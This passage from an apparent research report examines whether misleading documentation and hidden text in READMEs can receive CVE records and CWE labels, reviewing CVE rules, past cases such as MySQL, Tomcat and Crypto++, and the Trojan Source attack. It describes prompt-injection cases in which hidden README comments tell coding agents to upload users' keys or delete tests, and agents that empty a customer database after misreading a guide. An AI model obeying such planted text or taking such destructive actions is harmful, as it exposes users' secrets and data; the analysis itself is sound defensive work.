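Much of the experimental evidence about hostile text cannot lead to a CVE record. Under rule 4.2.18, CNAs must not assign IDs to vulnerabilities created deliberately for education or research. That probably excludes the 0DIN repository, Shmueli's false guides and the READMEs that Kao and colleagues edited. These experiments can help show that a kind of text is dangerous, but a reporter who wants an ID needs a case in a real project.

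### Wrong instructions

A guide that fixes a download error by turning off the check that the server is genuine meets most of the CVE definition of a vulnerability. The weakness is familiar, and anyone who can intercept the connection can exploit it to replace the download with something harmful.

Two criteria in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's checklist conflict when documentation recommends disabling a security feature. A flaw is more likely to qualify as a vulnerability if it affects users who follow documented practices, but it may not qualify if exploiting it requires users to disable security features. A user who disables the feature because the documentation recommends it meets both conditions.

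The supplier's best defence is rule 4.1.3.5, under which CNAs should not treat an authorised user's change to the default settings as a vulnerability if the change is well documented or commonly understood. The supplier could argue that the user, or an agent working for the user, made such a change.

The argument depends on what "well-documented" means. If writing down the steps were enough, every dangerous instruction in the documentation would be excused. The rule makes more sense if the documentation must also explain the risk, since the rule is apparently meant to hold users responsible for choices they understood. A guide that presents the change as a fix for an error message would fail that test. But the rules do not define the term, so the result in the table is only moderately firm.

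The supplier can remove most of the doubt by agreeing that the misleading documentation is a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should accept a supplier's determination that its product has a vulnerability. A CVE record about an incorrect statement in the documentation of Apache Tomcat, a web server, is also a precedent.

If an installation guide names an outdated library version with a published vulnerability, that vulnerability already has an ID. Rule 4.2.15 forbids a separate ID for a vulnerability that is fully interdependent with another one. Similarly, under Rule 4.1.11, a product's advisory about a library update should cite the ID of the library's vulnerability. So none of the outdated installations in Bagmar and Saraf's tests would justify a new record.

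The two problems are not fully interdependent, because changing the version number in the guide protects its readers without any change to the library. A second record would still add little, because the library's record should already identify the affected versions.

### Claimable references

Claimable references fit the definition better than the other kinds. The definition requires only that someone *can* exploit the weakness, so it does not matter that the installation command is harmless until an attacker registers the name. A person who typed the same command would get the same package, so the harm does not depend on an agent's misunderstanding. If the name also appears in a dependency list, as the misspelling `tdqm` does, the reporter can largely avoid the argument about whether documentation is part of the product.

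A reference can be sound when the maintainer writes it and become unsafe later, for example if a project owned the domain in its setup guide but let it lapse. Rule 4.1.13 allows for this, because CNAs may treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as new vulnerabilities. One of its examples is cryptography that became insecure as computers grew faster, even though the cryptography itself, like the text of the setup guide, had not changed.

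Each maintainer whose repository contained the name `react-codeshift` could have removed the danger by deleting it. This meets a requirement in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's checklist that a change in the affected product itself must be able to solve the problem. A supplier might still answer that the danger lies outside its product, with some support from what happened next. Eriksen removed the immediate danger by registering the name himself, without changing any of the repositories, and it would be odd for a vulnerability in a project to vanish because a stranger published an empty package on npm. But a second remedy does not seem a good reason to deny that there was a flaw.

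The number of IDs is harder to settle. Under Rule 4.2.13, a CNA must not assign more than one ID when several products are vulnerable because they share the same code. It should assign different IDs if the products do not share code or if it is unsure. If the copied instructions that spread the name `react-codeshift` count as shared code, one record could cover every repository. Otherwise, a CNA that followed that recommendation could end up with hundreds of records, each about one line of text.

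### Agent-only misreadings

The instruction "Start with an empty database" meets the harm requirement in the first half of the definition but may not meet the rest of that half. An agent that empties the customer database destroys data, but nobody exploited anything, and a competent developer would have found the instruction adequate. The second half is easier to meet because it does not mention exploitation. A company surely has an implicit policy against deleting its customers' records, and the guide is one of the conditions that allowed the agent to violate it.

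Rule 4.1.13 provides the best argument for assigning an ID anyway. Its examples include changing attitudes to protocols that send data unencrypted, citing CVE-2020-29380. Sending data unencrypted was once ordinary practice and became a vulnerability when expectations changed. The readership of documentation is changing in a similar way. If agents become the main readers, a maintainer whose guide regularly leads them to delete data could no longer defend the guide by pointing out that people understand it.

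One weakness of the comparison is that an unencrypted protocol exposes everyone who uses it, whichever program they choose, whereas a misreading depends on the agent. Ambiguous text probably has effects as uneven as those of the attacks in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, where changing the harness could reverse the result. If so, the agent looks at least as faulty as the text. Rule 4.1.13 is also optional (a MAY), so a CNA that finds the comparison unconvincing can decline.

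The maintainer might prevent the loss by rewording the guide, or the vendor might prevent it by making the agent ask before it deletes anything. Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs should consider whether flaws are independently fixable when deciding whether they are separate vulnerabilities. This might suggest that there is one vulnerability in the guide and another in the agent.

Rule 4.1.10 suggests counting a single vulnerability. When two interdependent conditions cause a vulnerability, CNAs should count them together, as with a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow does. Here, the loss occurs only when the text is ambiguous and the agent does not check. Neither rule determines whose product would have the vulnerability, but Rule 4.2.14, on products that use another product's functionality or specification, is relevant to that question.

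A CNA that is unsure which of these rules to follow should lean towards assigning a CVE ID under rule 4.4.3, so the negative result in the table is weak. Most CNAs would probably not be unsure, because the rules allow them to refuse when there is neither an attacker nor an identifiable mistake.

### When the supplier refuses

Under Rule 4.1.1, CNAs should accept a supplier's finding that its product has a vulnerability, but no rule recommends that they accept a finding that it does not. A maintainer who wants a record for a dangerous setup guide will therefore usually get one. Maintainers who object can delay a record but cannot prevent it. According to a comment in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the program has no mechanism for blocking an assignment. If a supplier declines to assign an ID, someone else will, and the supplier can then dispute the result.

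When MITRE acts as CNA of last resort, it prefers the supplier to make the request. If the supplier is unwilling or unreachable, MITRE accepts a request from the person who found the flaw. The requester must identify what is affected, categorise the flaw and express a good-faith belief that it is valid under the rules. MITRE then looks for reasonable evidence where practical.

MITRE gives priority to vulnerabilities that it can identify with little effort and whose listing serves the public, and it describes 2026 as a hard year for everyone who handles vulnerability data, largely because of AI. Anyone can check in a minute whether an installation command in documentation names an unregistered package, but confirming that some agents sometimes misread a sentence would take many runs with several agents.

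The CVE Program explained in 2024 that when a supplier is a CNA, its right of first refusal includes the first opportunity *not* to assign an ID. If the flaw is public and a Root overrules the supplier, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. If the flaw is private, the reporter needs the dispute procedure only when the supplier denies that the vulnerability exists. When the supplier accepts that it does but chooses not to assign an ID, the reporter can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one, as version 4.2.0 makes clear.

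The 72-hour limit on the supplier's answer may help less than it seems. According to January minutes of the CVE Board (2026), the period is meant to begin only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. That is narrower than the text of rule 4.2.1.2, under which a supplier's silence for 72 hours is enough to bring in the Root. In a documentation case, the two sides usually disagree about whether a vulnerability exists at all, so on the Board's reading the 72 hours might not start until they had settled that question.

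The Board was discussing a case in which a supplier's CNA had decided that a reported problem was not a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the dispute for the researcher and eventually published the record itself. According to the minutes, existing guidance does not clearly cover every situation, and researchers often cannot see how a CNA reached its decision.

A dispute begins with a written explanation to the CNA. Under the 2022 version of the CVE Program's dispute policy, the CNA had three business days to acknowledge it and five more to decide, and could ask for more time. Anyone who disagreed with the decision could appeal to the Root, then to the top-level Root, and then to the Council of Roots, whose decisions were final. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) reported that the program revised the policy in July 2025 because many people found the process opaque.

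Under the 2022 policy, a patch for a bug does not prove that the bug was a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, a maintainer who rewrites a dangerous sentence in the documentation has not conceded that the old one deserved a CVE ID. This should make maintainers more willing to correct the text promptly, even while they contest the CVE record.

Suppliers do not always expect their decisions about CVE IDs to be overruled. In *a CVE dispute*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes becoming a CNA as gaining the power to decide which of the project's flaws get an ID. After curl refused to assign an ID to one reported flaw, the reporter escalated the matter. Stenberg, posting as bagder, published MITRE's notice telling curl that it had opened the dispute procedure. He withheld details of the flaw while the dispute was open, but explained that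 curl had thought the circumstances did not justify an ID.

Once a record exists, it seldom disappears. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted dispute outcomes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 records labelled 2025, 120 carried a "disputed" tag in early January 2026, while CNAs had rejected only 18 after a dispute. Beardsley suggests that the process may be so cumbersome that most people do not bother with it. His count also leaves out refusals to create a record, and even a wrongful refusal would leave no trace on the public CVE list. Even so, a doubtful record about a README would probably stay on the list with a "disputed" tag.

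Enough of these cases could change the rules, because rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider whether and how to update its guidance if a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like" issue. A new rule would not apply retroactively to IDs that CNAs had already assigned, so the first few decisions about documentation would stand even if the program later took a different view.

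## Earlier CVEs for wrong documentation and deceptive text

The current CVE rules don't provide for wrong documentation, but suppliers and MITRE have issued CVE records for it since at least 2010. In June 2017, a few lines of sample code in Oracle's manual for the MySQL database started a debate about whether wrong documentation should get such records. The debate took place on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security.

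### The MySQL sample

The sample showed how to close a "statement", the object that holds a database query. If closing failed, the sample passed the same statement back to the MySQL library to get the reason. But the library freed the statement's memory even when closing failed, so a program that copied the sample would then read freed memory. This flaw, called use-after-free, can crash a program and sometimes cause worse harm.

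In *MySQL - use-after-free after mysql_stmt_close()*, Pali Rohár (2017) said he had reported the problem through an intermediary in April. The team behind MariaDB, a fork of MySQL, replied that the fault was Oracle's, since MariaDB's own manual did not contain the sample code in question. Oracle told him nothing. Rohár did not know where to file. If the manual was right, the library was broken and MySQL needed a CVE ID; otherwise, every program written from the manual needed its own. Nobody knew how many such programs existed, though he could name one, a Perl driver for MySQL.

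Oracle then corrected the sample without announcing it. Adam Maris of Red Hat concluded from the correction that the manual had been wrong, so each application that had copied the sample should get its own CVE. The driver received one. According to NVD's *CVE-2017-10788* (2017), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the driver's developers introduced the flaw by relying on Oracle's incorrect documentation and code examples.

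Kurt Seifried (2017), also at Red Hat, thought the documentation might deserve records of its own. He divided it into three classes:

- Official documentation that tells readers to do something insecure, such as turning off all encryption to make a product work more easily, should probably get a CVE.
- For official code samples, the programs that copy them already get CVEs, but a further record might warn people that the sample is bad.
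- Unofficial advice that many people copy, such as answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, he left open.

His best argument was about settings. When an administrator follows advice to turn off encryption, the insecurity exists only in that administrator's configuration and not in any shipped code, so nobody would issue a record for it under Maris's approach. This argument is stronger now than it was in 2017, because a coding agent that follows a guide and disables a certificate check may change only one machine or one private repository, where researchers are unlikely to look.

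The replies were mostly about how many CVEs the proposal would create. Kurt H Maier (2017) liked the proposal but asked whether every bad idea would get a CVE or only those that expose a real line of attack, and joked that Stack Overflow would soon use up the CVE numbers. Seifried answered that advice to turn off a firewall or antivirus program clearly qualified. He added that even if nobody could fix the problem, people could choose their products with better information. For Stack Overflow, he said it depended on whether anyone cared enough to do the work.

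Seth Arnold (2017), of the software company Canonical, preferred to vote down a bad Stack Overflow answer and add a comment explaining the danger, so that the warning sat beside the mistake. This may well work better for agents than a CVE record, because an agent that fetches the page will probably receive the comment too, and it has no particular reason to check the CVE list first. But a README has no comment section, and its maintainer may do nothing. Brian May (2017) pointed out that the administrator's guide for OpenLDAP, a directory server, still contained an insecure example without a warning, although the example had come up on the mailing list in March 2015.

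### Oracle's objections

Feng Cao (2017) of Oracle voted no. Cao argued that most documentation has no version control, that the standard naming scheme for products has no category for documentation, and that people would easily confuse CVE records for documentation with records for code fixes.

The point about versions was fair for Oracle's own manual, a website that had just changed without notice. But rule 5.1.3 of the current CVE rules lets a record identify a product by dates. Dates would have worked fairly well here, since Rohár quoted the bad sample on 8 June and Maris mentioned the correction on 15 June. A README in a repository is easier to identify by date, because the repository keeps every earlier wording and the date of each change. Dates are less help to a user whose agent worked from an old copy of the page.

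Cao's naming scheme was Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which lets scanning software match vulnerability records to the products on a machine. CPE covers applications, operating systems and hardware, so a record about documentation has to use the name of the software that the documentation describes. This works, but a scanner will flag every affected copy of the software, including copies whose owners never read the documentation.

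Oracle itself soon caused confusion when it published CVE-2017-3635 for MySQL in July 2017 and listed the problem as fixed in versions 5.5.57, 5.6.37 and 5.7.19. Tomas Hoger (2017) of Red Hat found that the related code change did not seem to address the use-after-free. Oracle had also added a note about its corrected manual pages, and Hoger concluded that the CVE was "effectively for buggy documentation" and that the version numbers were not really relevant. Anyone who upgraded MySQL without changing their own program would still have had the bug.

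The description added to the confusion by warning that an attacker could crash the MySQL server, when the program at risk was the one that had copied the sample. Rohár complained that nobody could tell from the record what the CVE was for, and asked whether anyone needed one like it. Red Hat decided that the CVE did not apply to its MySQL and MariaDB packages, because Oracle's manual is not part of them. That decision is a practical precedent for treating a separately published manual as outside the software product, even when the supplier has filed the record against the software.

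### An overstated protection and a missing warning

Oracle could have avoided most of the confusion by writing a better record, as Apache did five years later. Tomcat's documentation had claimed that the EncryptInterceptor component made it possible to run a cluster of Tomcat servers over an untrusted network. The component keeps the traffic secret and protects it from tampering, but it does not protect against every risk, particularly attacks that knock the cluster out of service. The Apache Software Foundation's *CVE-2022-29885 Apache Tomcat EncryptInterceptor* (2022) opens its description with the documentation error. It also lists the affected Tomcat versions and advises users who need full protection to use an alternative such as a virtual private network.

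Apache rated the documentation error Low, while NVD scored it 7.5 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-29885* gives it 3.7 and the status "will not fix" because a patch would not directly improve Tomcat's security. Red Hat is right about the software, but the people at risk were administrators who had believed the manual, and they needed to know it was wrong more than they needed a patch. The advisory warned them of the error and gave them a remedy they could apply themselves.

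The Crypto++ case concerned an omission in the documentation. Crypto++ is an encryption library whose code contains many checks, meant for developers, that stop the program when something looks wrong. The project's own build system turns these checks off by defining a setting called NDEBUG, but the documentation did not mention that people using other build systems, such as CMake, had to define it too. If a check then stopped a program in production, the operating system might save the program's memory, including any secrets, to a crash file. Some systems also send crash reports to the platform's owner.

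Jeffrey Walton (2016) asked oss-security on the project's behalf, *Does a documentation bug elevate to CVE status?* MITRE (2016) replied about an hour later, assigning CVE-2016-7420 and adding that, in general, "documentation bugs can have CVEs." MITRE had therefore already given an official answer to the "old question" that Seifried raised the following June, at least for cases where a project's own documentation was at fault.

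CVE-2010-4179, MITRE's easiest earlier example, is the closest of these cases to a wrong instruction. Red Hat's installation guide for Enterprise MRG, a system for messaging and distributed computing, told administrators to let a management console submit jobs on behalf of users. According to Red Hat's *RHSA-2010:0921* (2010), anyone able to publish messages to the system's broker could then run jobs as any other user except root, the administrator account with full control. Following the guide made systems insecure, but the software also lacked adequate access control on the channel the guide said to open, and Red Hat fixed the problem with updated packages. The case is therefore weaker support for assigning a CVE when only the text is wrong.

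Crypto++ also changed its code. In *CVE-2016-7420 (Info Disclosure due to assert)* (2016), a notice to Linux distributions and others four days after the assignment, Walton explained that the project had re-engineered the checks. He wrote that documenting their behaviour had not reduced the risk and had "simply moved the blame around". Debian's *CVE-2016-7420* nevertheless treats the record as covering only the documentation bug. The result is the untidiness that Cao feared. Years later, Debian still lists its packages of Crypto++ 8.4 to 8.9 as vulnerable, with the urgency "unimportant", although the CVE description stops at version 5.6.4.

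Peter Gutmann (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, called the Crypto++ record a "bogus CVE" and asked how anyone could document all the ways people might misuse code. He was responding to Walton's later recollection that outsiders had ported the library with the wrong build settings and that "the CVE folks" had then told the project it should have documented the behaviour. The record looks more reasonable in light of the messages from 2016, which show that Walton reported the documentation gap himself and that it concerned one particular setting on which the library's safety depended.

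Gutmann's objection applies much more strongly to misreadings that only agents make. A maintainer can be expected to state a build requirement, but cannot foresee every wrong guess an agent might make about what "start with an empty database" means.

### How insecure defaults gained acceptance

Insecure default settings were also once a doubtful case for a CVE. In 2013 Seifried asked the oss-security mailing list whether a common configuration that people had come to regard as insecure could deserve one. He noted that suppliers had once routinely shipped systems with every service switched on. Tim (2013), a participant, thought the question was a big grey area.

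Seifried raised a related problem with the CVE board in June 2016. He had found recipes for Docker, a tool that packages software with everything it needs to run. Some downloaded a script over an unencrypted connection and ran it immediately, in one case with root privileges. He asked at what point "downloads random stuff and runs it" deserves a CVE. The first factor he listed against assigning an ID was a document explaining what the recipe does and that it is dangerous.

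MITRE's CVE team answered by describing its current practice for products that fetch and run code over unencrypted connections. MITRE always accepted a vendor's request for an ID to mark a required security update. It sometimes rejected requests from people unconnected with the code and suggested that they consult the vendor. An outsider could succeed with a credible account of how likely an attack was, provided the vendor did not claim that the software was working as designed. An outsider's request had succeeded in this way in the case of the hardware maker ASUS, which had refused to respond.

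The team concluded that CNAs should focus somewhat more on whether an ID would help organisations manage risk, and somewhat less on having a complete theory of vulnerabilities. By that standard, Apache's record was worth having and Oracle's was nearly useless, though both concerned a mistake in a manual. The message described how MITRE worked in 2016 and does not bind CNAs today, but Rule 4.2.2.2, on disclosing flaws when other people need to act, partly follows the same approach.

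MITRE's preference for requests from vendors also limits what the documentation cases show. Red Hat announced the error in its own guide, Walton asked for an ID on behalf of Crypto++, Oracle apparently assigned one for its own manual, and Apache published its own advisory. These cases confirm that a willing supplier can get a CVE for bad documentation, but none shows an outsider getting one over the supplier's objection, so they offer little support to a researcher whose report the maintainer has rejected.

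Insecure defaults got past that stage because so many records accumulated. One participant sent the CVE Board a list of examples that CNAs had already assigned, for a discussion of whether such IDs were proper. In February 2021 the board was still discussing a complaint by Jerry Gamblin, who had written about "CVE stuffing", about records for an insecure default administrator password in Docker images (CVE Board, 2021). A proposed vote on allowing IDs for insecure defaults was on the board's list of future topics in October 2022 and again in January 2025.

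The objections to treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities resembled those to documentation. They were that "insecure" is subjective and changes in meaning over time, and that suppliers might make worse design choices just to avoid a record. The rules still recommend treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. By mid-2026, *CWE-1188*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, listed 429 vulnerabilities of this type.

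Documentation could go the same way, with practice coming first and a rule later. It is much further from a rule, though, because the CVE Program has only a handful of records from a dozen years to codify, and none of them involves a coding agent reading a guide. An insecure default is also present in every fresh installation, where anyone can check it, while a bad sentence in a guide has no effect until somebody follows it.

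### Trojan Source

The documentation cases all involve text that would mislead people. A different precedent covers text that looks harmless to a person but has another effect on a machine. *Trojan Source*, by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, showed how to write code that reads one way on screen and another way to a compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program.

Their main method uses Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode includes invisible control characters that change the direction of text on screen. An attacker can put these characters in a program's comments and quoted strings, where most compilers ignore them. The characters rearrange what a reviewer sees, but the compiler processes the text in its stored order.

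In one of their examples, a Python function appears to subtract money from Alice's bank account. The reviewer sees the word `return` inside a comment, where it would have no effect, but Python executes it, so the function ends early and Alice's balance stays at 100 instead of falling to 50. Another version of the attack uses look-alike letters. Two functions appear to be called `sayHello`, but one name has a Latin H and the other an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, so a program can call the wrong function without anybody noticing.

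Boucher and Anderson began telling suppliers in July 2021 and gave them 99 days before publication. Many suppliers found the report hard to classify, and recipients tended to dismiss problems that did not match a familiar type of flaw. A CVE would have helped get their attention, but the affected supplier normally requests it. The two eventually turned to MITRE, the issuer of last resort. On 18 October, two weeks before the deadline, MITRE issued CVE-2021-42574 for the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 for the look-alike letters, both against the Unicode specification.

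Here outsiders did get records without the supplier's agreement, and the supplier objected. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, had its position added to each description. According to NVD's text, the Consortium says the reordering comes from the nature of international text and can affect applications that support Unicode. It also says that it had already documented this class of problem and published guidance on preventing it, and that the specification lets applications adapt how they display program text. Its objection to *CVE-2021-42694* is similar, and NVD marked both records as disputed. TechTarget also reported that critics thought the technique had been known for years, which affects how much credit the researchers deserve but not whether the technique can work against current compilers.

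Most of the fixes came from makers of other products. Of the 19 suppliers that Boucher and Anderson contacted, nine committed to releasing a patch:

- The Rust compiler now gives an error when it finds the raw control characters, and the GCC compiler warns about their misuse by default.
- GitHub displays a warning banner and makes the characters visible. Bitbucket, GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code also show them.
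- LLVM, another compiler project, put its check in a separate code-checking tool because it worried about performance.
- The Java team declined to change the language and called the attack a problem for code editors.

When the paper came out, no language specification had changed, though someone had proposed a Unicode working group on the problem. The CVEs named the Unicode standard, but other people made the fixes. Boucher and Anderson still found that a CVE made recipients more likely to read and understand a report. A CVE for deceptive text can evidently help even when the maintainers of the product it names deny responsibility.

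Like Trojan Source, a README with a hidden comment relies on a difference between what a reviewer sees and what the machine receives. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists Trojan Source among the threats to coding agents, since a user approving a command that runs with administrator rights could approve a different command from the one on screen.

But a Trojan Source file deceives the person reviewing the code, not the compiler, which always processes the file as the language's rules require. An agent has no such rules to follow when it finds a hidden instruction to upload private files. Some agents refuse and others comply, so an agent vendor would have a much harder time blaming Markdown for allowing comments than compiler developers would have blaming Unicode.

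Compilers can also look for direction changes that a comment or string opens and never closes. Boucher and Anderson suggest banning these, and software can detect them exactly. But detecting one does not show whether anyone meant to deceive. When GitHub searched more than a billion commits (saved changes to code) for this pattern, 98.8% of the results were false positives. Boucher and Anderson suspect that developers' tools inserted most of them by mistake, and do not expect such a high rate when compilers or code viewers run the check in practice.

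A harness could similarly reveal or remove hidden comments in a README, although most of those are harmless too. This would not catch "start with an empty database", which is visible and contains no suspicious characters. Neither Trojan Source nor the documentation records provide a precedent for issuing a CVE against a sentence that is accurate, visible and clear to a competent developer.

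## How weakness lists classify misleading text

The CWE labels on CVE records let people count similar mistakes across products. CWE has an entry for products that let hostile text steer a language model. It also has several entries for poor documentation, but none covers incorrect instructions. MITRE forbids using the broadest of these documentation entries to label real vulnerabilities.

### How prompt injection got an entry

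Anyone can propose a new type of weakness. According to MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE*, the proposer fills in a web form with contact information, details of the submission, related weaknesses and references. The proposal joins the CWE team's queue. After internal processing, the team adds it to a GitHub repository, where community partners can follow it and comment. The CWE AI Working Group reviews proposals that concern AI, according to Robust Intelligence's *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security through the Common Weakness Enumeration*.

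Adding prompt injection to the CWE list took more than one attempt. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists proposals from March and August 2023, and MITRE used parts of both in the final entry. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the main submission on 21 June 2024, and the working group commented on it over several meetings. MITRE (2024) released the entry, CWE-1427, in version 4.16 of the list on 19 November 2024, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

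### What CWE-1427 covers

MITRE places the weakness in a product that "uses externally-provided data to build prompts" in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's directives. In a coding agent, the harness builds the prompts, and a README only supplies some of the data. A record with this label therefore has to name the agent, or some other product that contains a language model, rather than the project the README documents.

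The definition also fits coding agents imperfectly. It involves two parties, a developer who writes the standing instructions and a user who types input, but a README usually comes from a third party. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to upload private files has treated a stranger's text as part of its user's task. In MITRE's first example, which is simpler, a web application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker types extra instructions after one of them. The application can prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. This kind of check would not work on a README, because a README may legitimately contain almost any sentence or command.

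MITRE's longer description does cover products that draw on outside sources such as Wikipedia, and in it MITRE advises developers to treat any source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious. In its guidance on choosing labels, however, MITRE says this label is for cases where the product fails to neutralise input while generating the prompt. If the main problem is that the product built its prompt from third-party sources "that should not have been trusted", as may happen in indirect prompt injection, the root cause may be a different weakness, which MITRE does not name.

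Misleading text could be classified as CWE-1427 (Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting) or CWE-829 (Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere). CWE-1427 fits if the agent should have read a README but ignored an instruction hidden in it, while CWE-829 fits better if the agent should never have loaded the text. CWE-1427 will usually be the right choice for an ordinary README, because a user who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to read the setup notes. Files that a tool loads automatically as standing instructions are harder to classify. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists one such flaw in the development platform Theia under both labels.

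CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input and fails to neutralise special elements that change the command's meaning. This classification is open to question, given David C's point that a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. MITRE answers in a note to its *CWE VIEW* on AI products that, for CWE's purposes, the distinction is "not necessarily as deep" as people in AI think. CWE classifies insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, settings or data.

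David C and MITRE can both be right, since he was concerned with how to fix the problem and MITRE with where to file it. But MITRE's approach favours filing it against the agent, because an agent, unlike a sentence in a README, has behaviour.

### What changed in 2026

MITRE released two major updates to the CWE list in 2026. Version 4.20, released on 30 April, changed CWE-1427's relationships to other entries, and version 5.0, released on 28 October, changed its examples. Neither changed the entry's definition or the guidance on when to use it, and CIRCL still gives its status as "Incomplete". By early December, CIRCL listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, including one in the IBM i operating system that has no apparent connection with language models.

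Version 4.20 added no new weaknesses, but it added the AI view, which collects 17 existing weaknesses that are specific to AI products or common in them. Four are specific to AI, including CWE-1427 and CWE-1426 (failure to check a model's output). The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses, such as path traversal. None of the 17 concerns documentation, and CWE-829 is not among them. MITRE acknowledged in the view's notes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the underlying weaknesses.

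According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of CWE lets entries record stages of AI development, such as training, as points where a mistake can enter. That suits CWE-1427, since a vendor can introduce the weakness by training a model on too few hostile examples, even if the harness is sound.

### CWE's documentation entries

MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* lists six entries in CWE's Documentation Issues group. Five cover missing or incomplete documentation of a product's design, inputs and outputs, execution or error handling. The sixth, CWE-1068, covers a product that does not match its documented design. A guide that recommends turning off a certificate check may have neither fault, because it can be complete and describe exactly what the software will do.

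Nobody may use the group itself to label a vulnerability, because CWE treats such groups as a way to organize entries and not as weaknesses. MITRE also prohibits using CWE-1059, Insufficient Technical Documentation, the parent of five of the six entries, for real vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE-1059* explains that it is "primarily a quality issue with no direct security implications". Poor documentation, MITRE reasons, affects security only indirectly, by making a product harder to maintain and wasting the time of people looking for flaws. At least three of the more specific entries have the same prohibition: MITRE's *CWE-1053*, MITRE's *CWE-1110* and MITRE's *CWE-1112*.

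That reasoning holds for the documentation MITRE had in mind when it derived CWE-1059 from a draft list of quality problems in 2018. An engineer who lacks a design document works more slowly, and any security harm comes later, through some other mistake. But when a coding agent carries out a setup guide, the guide's own commands can cause the harm. If one of them turns off a certificate check, the agent's next download is exposed. A person who types the same command is no safer, so the objection to MITRE's reasoning doesn't depend on AI.

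Apache has already used the prohibited label, CWE-1059. Thomas (2026), in *CVE-2026-59084*, announced in July that Tomcat's documentation had not clearly explained how to configure the EncryptInterceptor securely. Apache's 2022 record concerned the same component, whose protection the manual had overstated. NVD's *CVE-2026-59084 Detail* (2026) lists Apache as the source of the label. Apache rated the severity low, but OSV's *CVE-2026-59084* gives a critical score of 9.1. That score is hard to reconcile with a type of mistake that supposedly has no direct effect on security.

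The *Insufficient Technical Documentation* page on vuln.today, a site that gathers vulnerability records, lists only two other cases under this label. One involves functions of an undocumented protocol in Festo industrial equipment. In the other, a package for setting up cloud accounts advertised tamper-resistant logs that its code did not protect. Both products had faults beyond their documentation, so Tomcat is the only one of the three cases that is about text alone.

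The prohibition also makes documentation cases hard to count. A CNA that obeys it must either omit the CWE label or choose one for another weakness, and either way a search for documentation flaws will miss the record. By contrast, CNAs could file hundreds of insecure defaults under CWE-1188, where anyone could see how common they were.

### OWASP and ATLAS

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of the main risks to various kinds of software. Prompt injection is LLM01 on its list for language-model applications, which MITRE cites as a reference for CWE-1427. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), it is meant to help organisations identify and reduce the risks of autonomous systems. A heading on such a list can help a company decide which risks to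 worry about, even if it doesn't identify whose mistake caused a particular breach.

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, which differs from CWE in listing the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Suppose a hidden comment in a README tells agents to upload the user's keys. Hiding the comment is a technique, so it belongs in ATLAS. CWE-1427 applies to the agent that obeys, and LLM01 covers the risk to whoever deploys that agent. MITRE makes a similar distinction within CWE-1427, where it describes "prompt injection" as an "attack-oriented term" that people use whether or not this weakness made the attack possible.

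An ATLAS technique can therefore describe planted text accurately without establishing whether any product has a vulnerability. It is of little use when a maintainer makes an honest mistake, because there may be no attacker technique to describe.

### Labels for the five kinds

The best label depends on which product the record names. The suggestions below use entries from before version 5.0, so a CNA should also check the 16 added in October.

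| Kind | Label if the record names the documented project | Label if the record names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile project | CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, if the text contains or fetches harmful code. Otherwise none. | CWE-1427, with CWE-829 if the agent loaded the text as standing instructions |
| Planted text | As for a hostile project | As for a hostile project |
| Wrong instruction | No good fit. The nearest is the weakness that the reader ends up with, such as CWE-295, Improper Certificate Validation. | CWE-1426, weakly |
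| Claimable reference | CWE-829 | CWE-829, if the agent should have checked the name |
| Agent-only misreading | None | CWE-1426, or CWE-250 if the agent had more access than it needed |

CWE gives hostile projects and planted text the same labels because it classifies the flaw, not who wrote it. CWE-506 fits a setup guide that includes a script for stealing passwords. It fits less well for the sentence in jqwik that told agents to delete tests, which is malicious but isn't code in the usual sense. The agent's flaw is easier to label because obeying such a sentence is close to what CWE-1427 describes.

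Wrong instructions are the kind of misleading text that fits weakness lists worst. Suppose a CNA labels a record CWE-295 because a project's guide tells readers to turn off the certificate check. The project's own code may check certificates correctly, so a developer who looks there for the flaw will find nothing to fix. Oracle's MySQL record caused similar confusion by describing a faulty manual as a flaw in the server. On the agent's side, CWE-1426 covers a product that does not sufficiently check a model's output against its security policy. A harness that doesn't ask anyone before running a command that disables a security check could fall under it, but if the user told the agent to follow the guide, the vendor can reply that the agent followed the user's instructions.

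Claimable references fit the lists better, because CWE-829 covers functionality from a source outside the intended control. It fits best when the name also appears in a dependency list, because the project itself then pulls in code from whoever claimed the name. It fits less well when the name appears only in a README, because the reader or the agent then includes the code.

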